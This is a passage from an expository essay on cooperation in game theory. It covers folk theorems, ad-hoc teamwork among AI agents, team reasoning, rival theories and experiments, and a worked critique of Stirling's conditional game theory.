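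Without a known last round, there are too many equilibria. As Fudenberg and Maskin recount, James Friedman showed that players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the single game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium. This is one of the folk theorems, so called because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it. For instance, the prisoners could both stay silent for two rounds and then let $X_2$ confess alone in the third, repeating this cycle for ever. $X_1$ would average about 2.3 per round and $X_2$ about 3.3. If they are patient enough, $X_1$ will accept this because each would get only 2 per round if both always confessed. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) stresses that the theorem establishes which outcomes can be equilibria, not which ones the players will reach.

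Players may also be unsure how patient the others are. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) shows that a patient player may confess at once if it thinks the other is probably impatient. In the present game, suppose $X_1$ believes that $X_2$ will follow the retaliation strategy with probability $p$ and will otherwise confess from the start. $X_1$ should begin with silence only if $p \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.6, $p$ must be at least two thirds, even though two players could cooperate if each knew that the other's $\delta$ was 0.6.

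Mistaken observations are also a problem. If two prisoners both stay silent, but each has a 5 per cent chance per round of wrongly appearing to have confessed, permanent retaliation will begin after about ten rounds on average. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses statistical methods in an attempt to extend the folk theorem to players who observe one another imperfectly.

### Working with strangers

Teams that train together can avoid many of these problems because each agent can learn what the others usually do. In an open system, where agents come and go and no single designer builds them all, an agent may have to cooperate immediately with a partner it has never met. Self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself, is poor preparation for this because the agent may learn habits that work only with those copies.

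*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game in which two agents receive a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Every method did well with familiar partners in familiar settings. Agents trained by self-play in one setting failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play across many settings could handle the moved goals but did worse with new partners. When both the partner and the setting were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' method, which first trains a varied population of partners across many settings and then trains another agent to work with them.

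Zhang and colleagues also used Overcooked, a cooking game common in research on cooperation. On 100 kitchen layouts not seen in training, their method again did better than self-play across many settings, and methods trained on single layouts failed. When 73 people played with agents from six methods on two of the game's standard layouts, they scored highest with agents from the new method. The self-play agents in the new method's partner population had developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion just below a pot, some tended to move left, while others tended to move up or use the pot.

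Other attempts to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners have been less successful. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests methods in which an agent uses recent experience to adapt to new partners or layouts, without further training. These methods often did worse than simple random baselines.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that individual maximisers can learn to work with strangers if they train with enough different partners. But in the two-location game, the agents that did badly with new partners received the same reward as those partners, so sharing a goal did not solve the coordination problem that Hi-Lo players face.

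## Reasoning as a member of a team

Hi-Lo players already have the same utility, so a designer has no conflict between them to remove. But under the best-reply rule, each player chooses High only if it expects the other to choose High, and that expectation depends on what the other expects. This circular reasoning supports Low just as well as High.

Players who know each other to be rational cannot break the circle by assuming even odds, as Gold and Colman (2018) explain in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. If $X_1$ knows nothing else about $X_2$, it might give each of $X_2$'s choices a probability of one half, which makes High worth 1 and Low worth 0.5. If this argument for High were sound, $X_2$ could work through it too, predict that $X_1$ would choose High, and so be certain to choose High itself. That contradicts the even odds that $X_1$ started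 from.

Even odds can also favour the worse equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The game theorist Robert Aumann gave it these payoffs:

| Stag Hunt | $X_2$ hunts stag | $X_2$ hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| $X_1$ hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunters hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. If each hunter thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4.5 and hunting hare has one of 7.5. Both therefore hunt hare and get 7 each, when they could have got 9 each by hunting stag. A hunter should hunt stag only if the probability that the other will do so is above seven eighths.

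Unselfish preferences do not change Hi-Lo, and inequity aversion can leave two prisoners with a similar choice between equilibria. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) shows that even a fully shared goal can leave them with such a choice. In its example, a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each prisoner 8 if both stay silent and 6 if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both prisoners care about the average of their payoffs, the game becomes a version of Hi-Lo in which each outcome is worth the same to both: 8 if both stay silent, 6 if both confess and 5 if they choose differently.

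A preference for returning kindness doesn't help Hi-Lo players avoid Low either. When both choose Low, each is already doing as much for the other as it can, given the other's choice, so neither has been unkind, and reciprocity gives neither a reason to switch.

### Changing who the agent is

Gold and Sugden conclude that the unit of agency has to change as well as the payoffs. A best-reply reasoner asks "What should I do?" A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of actions that is best for the team, and then does its own part. If $U(a)$ is the value of profile $a$ to the team, the reasoning has these premises:

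- I am a member of the group $S$.
- It is common knowledge in $S$ that every member identifies with $S$, which means thinking of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
- It is common knowledge in $S$ that every member wants $U$ to be as large as possible.
- It is common knowledge in $S$ that the profile $a^*$, and no other, gives $U$ its highest value.

The conclusion is that I should choose my part of $a^*$. Something is common knowledge in a group if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

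In Hi-Lo, the natural choice for $U$ is the payoff that both players receive. The best profile is then for both to choose High, so each chooses High. This conclusion doesn't depend on either player expecting the other to choose High. A team reasoner still has to know how its partner reasons, but it can know this without first working out what the partner will choose, for instance because one designer wrote both programs.

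Ordinary individual reasoning is the special case in which the team has one member. Gold and Sugden argue that a person can't reason as an individual and as a member of a larger team at the same time, because working out how to reach a goal requires having already settled whose goal it is.

Hi-Lo is the strongest case against treating the best-reply rule as a complete guide to cooperation, but it gives Stirling less support than one might expect. He holds that individual rationality leaves out a kind of group interest. In Hi-Lo, the team's payoff is identical to each member's, so the usual model leaves out no interest. It fails to explain how the players get from an interest they both recognise to an action by each of them.

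A designer can sometimes take that step for the agents. *Team agency and conditional games* (Hofmeyr and Ross, 2019) recounts how the economist Michael Bacharach explained team reasoning. He first imagined a director who works out the best profile and tells each member its part. Team reasoning is "do-it-yourself direction." The designer who installed the best pair of sensor rules in the beam-lifting robots was a director in this sense. The robots would need to reason as a team in a situation that the designer had not worked out in advance.

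Bacharach's own example was the offside trap in football. If all the defenders rush forward at the right moment, they leave the attackers offside, but the trap fails if one stays behind. A director would have no time to give orders, so each defender has to recognise what the team should do.

Team reasoning doesn't determine what each member should do when several profiles are equally good. For example, three robots that must cover two sites have six best arrangements, so none of them can work out which site to go to by asking what the team should do. They need something else to distinguish the arrangements, such as a number painted on each robot.

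### What the team wants and who belongs to it

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden developed the two best-known versions of team reasoning. In *Team reasoning and cooperation*, Gold (2014) compares their answers to two questions that the basic theory leaves open: where the team's payoff function comes from, and why anyone identifies with the team.

Bacharach put no conceptual limits on what a team's goal could be. He expected it to respect the Pareto principle and some principle of fairness, but offered this as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. In an early illustration, he used the average of the members' payoffs as the goal. He allowed that a team's goal could leave some members worse off, since he thought group identification might explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for the cause.

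Sugden sees mutual advantage as the purpose of team reasoning, so a team's goal must benefit every member by that member's own standards. This rules out simply adding up the payoffs. Suppose one plan gives two agents 10 and 0, while acting separately gives them 4 each. The plan has the larger total, but Sugden's team would reject it because the second agent would be worse off. This requirement suits programs with different owners, but when robots share a single owner, there may be no reason to protect each robot's separate payoff.

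The two economists also disagree about how people come to think as a team. Bacharach thought it depends on a person's frame, the set of concepts they use to think about a situation. Someone whose frame lacks the concept "we" cannot ask what we should do. He proposed that people are more likely to adopt a frame that includes it when they notice that reasoning separately could leave them all with a worse outcome than they could reach together.

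Hi-Lo makes that common interest obvious. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may notice it but may also notice the chance of being double-crossed. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. On his account, people don't choose the we-frame, but someone who adopts it reasons as a team member.

Sugden leaves more to choice, since a person may see that a problem concerns the team and still decline to endorse team reasoning. Someone who endorses it acts on it only with assurance, meaning a reason to believe that the other members identify with the group and will also act on team reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that each country ratifies separately but that none has to act on until enough have ratified it. A public promise could provide the assurance, as could long experience of people helping one another in similar situations.

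In his later work, Sugden requires only that a team's plan give each member more than it could guarantee itself alone. Gold and Colman observe that both players choosing Low can then count as a team solution to Hi-Lo. A player can guarantee itself an average of two thirds by choosing High one third of the time, while both choosing Low pays each player 1. This version may describe real conventions well, since people often keep to arrangements that are good enough. But a designer who adopts it gives up what made team reasoning attractive in Hi-Lo, which was that it singled out High.

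Neither economist thinks that instrumental rationality can require people to identify with a team, because all instrumental reasoning starts from some agent's goals. The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed. She held that a theory of rational choice should also settle what the unit of agency ought to be, and that an individual can recognise that a group would achieve outcomes the individual prefers. Gold and Colman reply that she puts the individual's goals first without saying why, and they expect a better answer to come from morality. Designers avoid much of this problem because they can choose a robot's team when they program it. They still have to justify that choice to anyone whose interests the team ignores.

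### When a partner may not be on the team

Bacharach's theory of circumspect team reasoning drops the assumption that everyone identifies with the group. Each player independently has a probability $\omega$ of seeing the problem as one for the team. Players who see it this way know $\omega$ and follow the plan with the highest expected payoff for the team. The others make a default choice, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to confess.

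Consider a version of the dilemma in which staying silent alone is costlier than before:

| Costlier Prisoner's Dilemma | $X_2$ stays silent | $X_2$ confesses |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ stays silent | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| $X_1$ confesses | 4, −1 | 2, 2 |

If the team's payoff is the sum of the players' payoffs, it is 6 for mutual silence, 4 for mutual confession and 3 if only one prisoner is silent. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 2 gives the more convenient values 1, 0 and −0.5, without changing which plan is best.

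Suppose the plan is for every team reasoner to stay silent. Both players are team reasoners with probability $\omega^2$, and exactly one is with probability $2\omega(1-\omega)$. If neither is, both confess and the team gets 0. The plan's expected value is therefore

$$\omega^2 - 0.5 \times 2\omega(1-\omega) = \omega(2\omega - 1).$$

A plan for both prisoners to confess is worth 0. A plan for only one named prisoner to stay silent, if that prisoner is a team reasoner, is worth $-0.5\omega$. Joint silence is the best plan only if $\omega$ is above one half. More generally, if the team's payoff when only one prisoner is silent is a negative number $u_F$ on the same scale, the threshold is $2u_F/(2u_F - 1)$.

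Prisoners who each maximise the team's payoff individually can still settle on the worse plan. If a partner on the team plans to confess, confessing is the best reply at every value of $\omega$, so both could settle on confession even at $\omega = 0.9$. If a partner on the team plans to stay silent, silence is the best reply whenever $\omega$ is above one quarter, so both could settle on silence at $\omega = 0.4$, although joint confession would be better for the pair. Team reasoners avoid both mistakes because they compare the plans as wholes.

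The result depends heavily on the team's payoff function. In the original dilemma, where a prisoner who stays silent alone gets 1, the pair gets a total of 5 if only one stays silent and 4 if both confess. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs therefore stays silent however small $\omega$ is. If the team cares about whichever prisoner does worse, a team reasoner stays silent only when $\omega$ is above two thirds in the original game, or above six sevenths in the version where staying silent alone has a lower payoff.

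Sugden objects that a team reasoner can do badly with an unreliable partner. In the costlier game with $\omega = 0.6$, joint silence is the best plan for the pair, but a prisoner who follows it has an expected payoff of only $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 = 1.4$, while confessing guarantees 2. Silence gives the team reasoner an expected payoff of at least 2 only if $\omega$ is 0.75 or more. Bacharach accepts the lower individual payoff because a team reasoner aims at the team's payoff. Sugden's team reasoner would confess unless he had assurance about the other prisoner.

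For a team of expendable robots, Bacharach's rule is better if the designer has chosen the right $U$. The designer can interpret $\omega$ as the proportion of agents in an open system that run the team's program. Even in Hi-Lo, if every agent outside the team always chooses Low, a team reasoner should choose High only when $\omega$ is above two thirds. The designer has more reason to make programs require assurance when they represent people, because their owners bear the losses when a partner confesses.

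Binmore takes payoffs to include everything that matters to a player, and he rejects the whole analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". Gold and Sugden agree that someone who treats the game as a problem for one person must confess, but they take the payoffs to be what each player wants when acting as an individual. A player who acts as a team member has a different objective. Whether the prisoners are still playing the same game depends partly on how one defines payoffs. Binmore's objection is weaker in Hi-Lo, because there the players' objectives don't change when they start to think as a team.

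### Rivals that keep the individual

Several theories try to explain, without treating the team as an agent, why players choose High. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed an extra axiom that rational players choose an equilibrium if it is better for everyone than the others. Gold and Colman complain that the axiom does not explain why players do this, and Harsanyi and Selten regarded it as a temporary measure.

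Harsanyi later abandoned the axiom because of an argument by Aumann. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who intends to hunt hare still prefers the other to hunt stag, since that yields 8 instead of 7. Such a hunter would also promise to hunt stag, so neither hunter can infer from an agreement to hunt stag what the other will do. The objection is weaker when a designer can install the axiom in every agent, because no agent then has to infer from a promise that the others follow it. The axiom still doesn't help the prisoners, whose only equilibrium is mutual confession.

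Level-$k$ reasoning, which is closely related to cognitive hierarchy theory, relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality. Level-0 players choose at random or pick whatever stands out. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level 0, level-2 players the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players in Hi-Lo choose at random, everyone at level 1 or above chooses High. In the Stag Hunt, the same assumption leads them all to hunt hare. The theory may predict people's behaviour, but it treats some players as less rational than others and lets them hold false beliefs about one another.

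Under strong Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as though the other could foresee its choice and give the best reply. High would then yield 2 and Low 1, so the player chooses High. Players need not believe that anyone can actually foresee their choices. The same reasoning leads players to hunt stag in the stag hunt, but to confess in the prisoner's dilemma.

A player might instead treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Most decision theorists reject this because my choosing High may suggest that you will too, but it doesn't cause you to. Even when the players are two copies of one program, neither copy's choice causes the other's. But the designer's choice of program causes both, so the designer can evaluate the two choices together, which is close to asking what the pair should do.

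Virtual bargaining is closer to team reasoning. Players consider what they would agree to if they could negotiate, and act on that without talking. In Hi-Lo, they would agree on High. Gold and Colman object that players have no reason to keep a bargain they never made. One could make a similar objection to team reasoning, since the best plan gives a player a reason to act only once that player identifies with the team. Programmers can install either rule, and it may be easier for a program to find the best plan than to predict the result of an imaginary negotiation.

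In the economist John Roemer's Kantian optimisation, each agent keeps its own preferences but chooses the action it would most like everyone to take, if everyone had to take the same one. This leads agents to choose High in the Hi-Lo game, hunt the stag in the stag hunt and stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma. It works badly when the best plan requires different actions, as when two robots should search different rooms. Roemer also has a version in which agents imagine everyone changing their effort in the same proportion, but this suits contributions to a common fund better than a choice of rooms.

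Players make the following choices if they all follow the same rule. The row for level-$k$ reasoning describes players at level 1 or above and assumes that level-0 players choose at random.

| Rule | Hi-Lo | Stag Hunt | Original Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply alone | Undetermined | Undetermined | Confess |
| Added axiom | High | Stag | Confess |
| Level-$k$ reasoning | High | Hare | Confess |
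| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | High | Stag | Confess |
| Kantian optimisation | High | Stag | Stay silent |
| Team reasoning, using the sum of payoffs | High | Stag | Stay silent |

If agents can practise, an individual rule can lead to the best joint outcome without anyone comparing joint plans. Suppose agents play a common-payoff game repeatedly, and a shared random draw selects one of them in each round. In Hi-Lo, where the lowest payoff is 0, the selected agent picks a new action at random with probability $e^{-\alpha U}$, where $U$ is the last payoff and $\alpha$ is a positive number, and otherwise repeats its last action. The agent that isn't selected repeats its last action. Agents therefore experiment more after a low payoff.

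In the long run, the probability of finding the agents at profile $a$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U(a)}$. If two profiles differ in one agent's action, the process moves from each to the other at a rate proportional to $e^{-\alpha U}$, where $U$ is evaluated at the profile it leaves. Multiplying each profile's long-run probability by this rate gives the same result for both, so moves in the two directions balance. With $\alpha = 3$, both Hi-Lo players choose High in about 95 per cent of rounds, and this share approaches 100 per cent as $\alpha$ increases.

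This method does reduce collective optimisation to individual behaviour, because each agent adjusts only its own action in response to its own payoff, but it has practical drawbacks. Starting from Low, the pair needs about 84 rounds on average to reach High when $\alpha$ is 3, and about 600 when $\alpha$ is 5. The agents must also sometimes leave a best reply, which violates the best-reply rule. Finally, the method depends on a common payoff. If each player in the original Prisoner's Dilemma experiments according to its own payoff, with $\alpha = 3$, both confess in about 91 per cent of rounds.

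### Experiments with people

Almost everyone chooses High in Hi-Lo experiments, even when the options have neutral names. In anonymous, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money, typically 40 to 50 per cent of people cooperate. Bacharach took this mix of cooperation and defection as support for his theory, in which some players see the game as the team's problem and others do not. But most rival theories also predict High, and many kinds of unselfish preference can explain cooperation in the dilemma.

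In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) tried to separate team reasoning from the pursuit of individual payoffs. They recruited 81 people, mostly students, and paired each with an unidentified partner. The participants first chose among five ways of assigning money to themselves and their partners in four short stories. A computer picked one decision at random, and each person received what they had assigned to themselves plus what their partner had assigned to them in that decision.

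In a story about raising funds for charity, one option gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, the largest total. Another gave them £6 and £4, the largest amount for the chooser. Of the participants, 59 per cent chose the largest total and 35 per cent took the most for themselves. The split was similar in a story about campaigning against genetically modified crops, at 49 to 36 per cent. In stories about a prize draw and a game of poker, only 23 and 22 per cent respectively chose the largest total, while 54 and 59 per cent took the most for themselves.

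The money alone can't explain this difference. Giving up £1 brought the partner an extra £3 in the poker story and only £2 in the charity story, yet generosity was much less common in the poker story. This fits Bacharach's view that the way people see a situation matters. However, the stories don't show that anyone reasoned as a team. Each person's choice changed the total by a fixed amount, so someone who wanted the largest total would choose the same option whatever the partner did.

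The same participants then played five abstract games, each with three options, labelled C, D and E in the table. The only Nash equilibrium was for both players to choose E, but each earned more if both chose C. The last column, calculated from the published payoffs, shows which choice would earn a player the most money on average if the partner chose at random.

| Game | C (best for the pair) | D | E (equilibrium) | Best reply to a random partner |
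|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | D |
| 2 | 56.8% | 3.7% | 39.5% | E |
| 3 | 55.6% | 39.5% | 4.9% | C or D |
| 4 | 86.4% | 6.2% | 7.4% | C |
| 5 | 54.3% | 0.0% | 45.7% | E |

In each game, most participants chose C, though its lead over E was not statistically significant in Games 2 and 5. Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. If they were right, they could have earned more by choosing another option, so Colman and colleagues infer that these players deliberately chose not to maximise their own payoffs.

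These results call for some caution, because the last column shows that level-$k$ reasoning about money could also explain the popular choices in Games 3 and 4. The largest majority for C was in Game 4, where a level-1 player would also choose C. In Game 3, the two popular options are the two that tie as best replies to a random partner. Games 1, 2 and 5 are better evidence against level-$k$ reasoning about money. In Game 5, E pays more than C whatever the partner does, yet over half the participants chose C.

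An individual who cares about the pair's total payoff could also choose C in Game 5. If the partner chooses C, the pair gets £16 if the individual also chooses C and £14 if the individual chooses E. Choosing C then requires only unselfish preferences and the expectation, which most C-choosers reported, that the partner will choose C. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against selfish maximising, but weaker evidence against maximising in general.

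In pure coordination games, unselfish preferences can't explain why people favour one equilibrium, so these games allow a more direct test of team reasoning against level-$k$ reasoning. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested the two theories in two experiments on how people coordinate on an option that stands out. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, the level-$k$ account. Drawing partly on questionnaires, they concluded that how players reason depends on the context of the decision.

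In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games to distinguish team reasoning from a simpler explanation of coordination, which is that people choose the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. The results were inconsistent with the simpler explanation, but they don't show how often people reason as a team outside such games.

### Teamwork without deliberation

People may also act as a team without reasoning in the way Bacharach describes. He held that someone who has identified the team's best plan is rationally committed to doing their part, because one cannot coherently will the plan without willing what it requires. Hofmeyr and Ross accept that people sometimes reason like this but doubt that it is typical. People also copy relatives or high-status members of their group without thinking, or identify emotionally with a group's symbols. Hofmeyr and Ross therefore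 prefer the term "team agency" and treat team reasoning as one way of producing it.

They count behaviour as chosen if incentives could change it, whether or not anyone deliberated. They cite experiments in which children as young as 14 months helped adults who pretended to struggle with a task, without direct reward. These children are unlikely to have compared joint plans. The evidence is suggestive at best, though, because a child can help an adult out of kindness without thinking of the two of them as a team.

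The objection also applies to many artificial agents. The Overcooked agents learned to work with varied partners by adjusting a network during training, without being given an explicit procedure for finding the team's best profile. A designer could still use team reasoning to specify what such agents should do, and leave open how they do it. Hofmeyr and Ross want a general account of team agency that doesn't depend on deliberation, and they find it in Stirling's conditional games, where agents' preferences can depend on what others prefer.

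## Preferences that depend on what others prefer

Hofmeyr and Ross use the example of a company board to show why a vote might depend on when the directors receive information. The chair wants the board to consider a risky takeover. If the chair sends the directors an analysis in advance, they may arrive with settled views to defend. If the chair hands out the same analysis at the meeting, they may watch one another while they make up their minds.

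Stirling's conditional game theory models agents whose preferences depend on what others prefer, such as directors who form their preferences during a meeting. Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, present it as a remedy for standard game theory's difficulties with complex social relationships. It developed from Stirling's satisficing theory, which scores each option separately for effectiveness and resource use. Both theories take their mathematics from probability theory.

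### Conjectures and concordance

A conjecture is a hypothesis about which action profile an agent likes best. If $X_1$ influences $X_2$, then $X_2$ has a conditional utility $u_{2|1}(a \mid b_1)$, which ranks the profiles $a$ separately for each profile $b_1$ that $X_1$ might like best. For example, a director may prefer to support the takeover if the chair most wants both of them to support it, and to oppose it if the chair most wants both to oppose it. Stirling says that $X_2$ is "in a state of suspense" about its own preferences until it knows what $X_1$ prefers.

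Stirling also wants to rank combinations of conjectures by how well they go together, which he calls concordance. *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making* (Stirling and Tummolini, 2018) gives the example of two agents who approach a doorway from opposite directions. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Concordance is highest if both have the same way of passing in mind. It is lower if one would most like both to keep left and the other would most like both to keep right, though both still want to get through. It is lower still if one wants both to keep left and the other wants them to collide.

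A concordance utility $U(b_1, b_2)$ gives each pair of conjectures a number that measures how compatible the agents' wishes are, not how much anyone benefits. High concordance doesn't require agreement. Hofmeyr and Ross point out that a penalty shoot-out, for example, works as a contest only if the striker and the goalkeeper want opposite things.

### Five principles and a product

Stirling derives the group's concordance from five principles:

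- Conditioning: an agent's preferences may depend on what other agents prefer.
- Endogeny: concordance must come from the influences among the members.
- Consistency: if the same information can be described either as $X_2$ responding to $X_1$ or as $X_1$ responding to $X_2$, both descriptions must give the same concordance.
- Monotonicity: if some members prefer one alternative and the rest are indifferent, the group must not prefer the other.
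- Acyclicity: influence never runs in a circle, so at least one agent has a categorical utility.

He then scales every utility so that no number is negative and the numbers add up to 1. A conditional utility must add up to 1 separately for each conjecture. His aggregation theorem states that the concordance of two agents is then

$$U(b_1, b_2) = u_1(b_1)\, u_{2|1}(b_2 \mid b_1).$$

This is also the rule for the probability that two events both happen, which is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Stirling adapts an argument that the physicist Richard Cox gave for probability in 1946. Let $F$ be the function that combines two utilities. With three agents, one can combine $X_1$ and $X_2$ and then add $X_3$, or combine $X_2$ and $X_3$ and then add $X_1$. The results agree only if

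$$F(F(x,y),z) = F(x,F(y,z)).$$

Cox showed that any differentiable solution has the form $f(F(x,y)) = f(x)f(y)$ for some function $f$. Stirling takes $f(x) = x$, so $F$ is multiplication.

The theorem depends heavily on the decision to scale utilities like probabilities. Addition also satisfies Cox's equation, since $f(x) = e^x$ gives $F(x,y) = x + y$. Stirling can exclude addition because he also requires the combined utilities to add up to 1, which is true of products of his scaled utilities but not of sums.

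For larger groups, one draws a network with an arrow from each agent to those it influences, and multiplies one utility per agent:

$$U(b_1, \dots, b_n) = \prod_i u_i(b_i \mid b_{\text{pa}(i)}),$$

where $b_{\text{pa}(i)}$ stands for the conjectures of the agents with arrows pointing to $X_i$. An agent without any such arrows has a categorical utility. The network has the same form as a Bayesian network, which computer scientists use to represent how random events depend on one another.

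Since each agent controls only its own action, Stirling reduces concordance to a group score $w(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for each action profile. This score is the sum of the concordance of all combinations of conjectures in which $X_1$'s favourite profile has $X_1$ doing $a_1$, $X_2$'s favourite profile has $X_2$ doing $a_2$, and so on. Summing $w$ over the other agents' actions then gives an individual score for each of an agent's own actions.

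### Buying a car

In Stirling's example, three agents buy a car together. $X_1$ chooses a convertible or a sedan, $X_2$ a domestic or a foreign manufacturer, and $X_3$ red or green. $X_1$ cares about the model and the manufacturer. The second column below gives its categorical utilities, and the columns after it give $X_2$'s utilities, with one column for each car that $X_1$ might like best.

| $X_1$'s favourite | $X_1$'s utility | $X_2$: domestic | $X_2$: foreign |
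|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

$X_3$ cares only about colour, but its preference depends on the model that $X_1$ wants and the manufacturer that $X_2$ wants.

| Model and manufacturer wanted | $X_3$: red | $X_3$: green |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible, domestic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
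| Convertible, foreign | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sedan, domestic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sedan, foreign | 0.8 | 0.2 |

To score a domestic green convertible, one adds up the two ways in which $X_1$ could want a convertible while $X_2$ wants a domestic car, and multiplies by $X_3$'s utility for green:

$$(0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.5) \times 0.9 = 0.23 \times 0.9 = 0.207.$$

The same calculation for a foreign green convertible gives $(0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5) \times 0.7 = 0.189$. The full set of group scores is:

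| | Domestic, red | Domestic, green | Foreign, red | Foreign, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.023 | 0.207 | 0.081 | 0.189 |
| Sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The domestic green convertible has the highest group score. When we add up the scores for each agent's own actions, $X_1$ is indifferent between the models at 0.5 each and $X_3$ prefers green by 0.574 to 0.426, but $X_2$ prefers foreign by 0.51 to 0.49, which conflicts with the group's best car.

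Stirling resolves such conflicts with security levels. He describes an agent's level as the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. But his formula sums over the others' actions before taking the worst case, so nothing is left to vary and each level is the agent's highest individual score. The group's level is the lowest of these divided by the number of agents, here $0.5/3$, or about 0.167. The domestic green convertible, the foreign red sedan and the foreign green convertible all reach it. $X_2$ accepts only a foreign car and $X_3$ only a green one, so the compromise is the foreign green convertible, with a group score of 0.189.

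Much of $X_2$'s preference for foreign cars comes from the foreign red sedan, which contributes 0.192 to their score of 0.51 even though nobody ends up buying it. Once the others have settled on a green convertible, a domestic one has a higher group score than a foreign one, so $X_2$ could raise the group score by switching. The compromise also depends on how the security level is defined. If it were the highest group score that an agent could guarantee by its own choice, it would be only 0.048 for each agent. Every action would then meet it, and the agents would buy the domestic car.

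### What the scaling assumes

Stirling says that scaling utilities to add up to 1 loses no generality, since an expected-utility representation leaves the zero point and the unit free. However, the preferences don't determine the scaled numbers. If $X_1$ wants a convertible and $X_2$ a domestic car, $X_3$ has a utility of 0.1 for red and 0.9 for green. Utilities of 0.4 for red and 0.6 for green would represent the same preference and also add up to 1. Changing only these two numbers lowers the domestic green convertible to 0.138 and makes the foreign red sedan the group's best car.

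Harsanyi's sum doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one agent's utility raises every total equally. A product depends on ratios, so the designer has to explain what it means for $X_3$ to like green nine times as much as red. A single zero also makes the whole product zero. If $X_3$ gave green a zero whenever the others wanted a foreign convertible, the foreign green convertible would score zero however much the others liked it.

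Scaling also makes utilities comparable between agents, since each agent has exactly one unit to divide among the options. An agent with strong preferences can concentrate its unit on a few options but can't have more than one unit. Because each conditional utility must add up to 1, $X_3$'s utilities cannot show that it would be happier overall if the others wanted a sedan.

Another difficulty is that the individual scores add up utilities over alternatives. The probability that one of several exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, but adding utilities makes less sense when only one car will be bought. Suppose the dealer lists the sedan as two trims, no agent cares about the difference, and every agent treats each trim as it treated the sedan before. After rescaling, $X_2$'s scores for domestic and foreign are equal. Both green convertibles now pass all the security levels,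 and the domestic one wins by 0.138 to 0.126, so listing the sedan twice changes which convertible the agents buy.

The group score can even override a unanimous preference. In a Hi-Lo game with categorical utilities, the payoffs can be scaled so that both players give 2/3 to both choosing High, 1/3 to both choosing Low, and 0 to a mismatch. Neither player influences the other, so the group score of a profile is the product of the two players' individual scores, which are 2/3 for choosing High and 1/3 for choosing Low. Both choosing High scores 4/9, a mismatch scores 2/9, and both choosing Low scores 1/9. The group therefore ranks a mismatch above both choosing Low, although both players have the opposite preference. Stirling's monotonicity principle doesn't prevent this because it applies to combinations of conjectures, not to the group score computed from them. He might reply that the theory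 is meant for groups whose members influence one another, and he says that aggregation gives no further insight into a group without influence. But he also presents standard game theory as a special case of his theory.

Stirling and his coauthors offer another argument for the product, based on what they call subjugation. An agent is subjugated if every combination of conjectures scores lower when the agent wants its favourite outcome than when it wants anything else. In *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction*, Stirling and Felin (2016) argue that subjugation is equivalent to a gambler accepting bets that lose money whatever happens. Because beliefs that obey the laws of probability prevent such losses, they infer that utilities that obey the same laws prevent subjugation.

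The product protects an agent with a categorical utility. If every combination containing $X_1$'s favourite scored lower, adding these scores over $X_2$'s conjectures would give the favourite a lower utility than the alternatives, so it would not be the favourite. The betting argument is weaker because it assumes that a fair price for a one-dollar bet on the event a gambler thinks most likely is more than 50 cents, but the most likely of three events may have a probability of only 0.4. Freedom from subjugation is also a modest guarantee, since the group score overrides the Hi-Lo players even though they have it.

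### Whether the product is still an aggregate

Stirling and Tummolini prefer "conglomeration" to "aggregation". They say aggregation turns individual votes into a group decision, while conglomeration combines the parts into a whole in which they remain distinct. But if an aggregation is any rule that computes a group ranking from the members' rankings, the product is also an aggregation. It takes more input, because each agent supplies a separate ranking for each thing that the agents influencing it might want.

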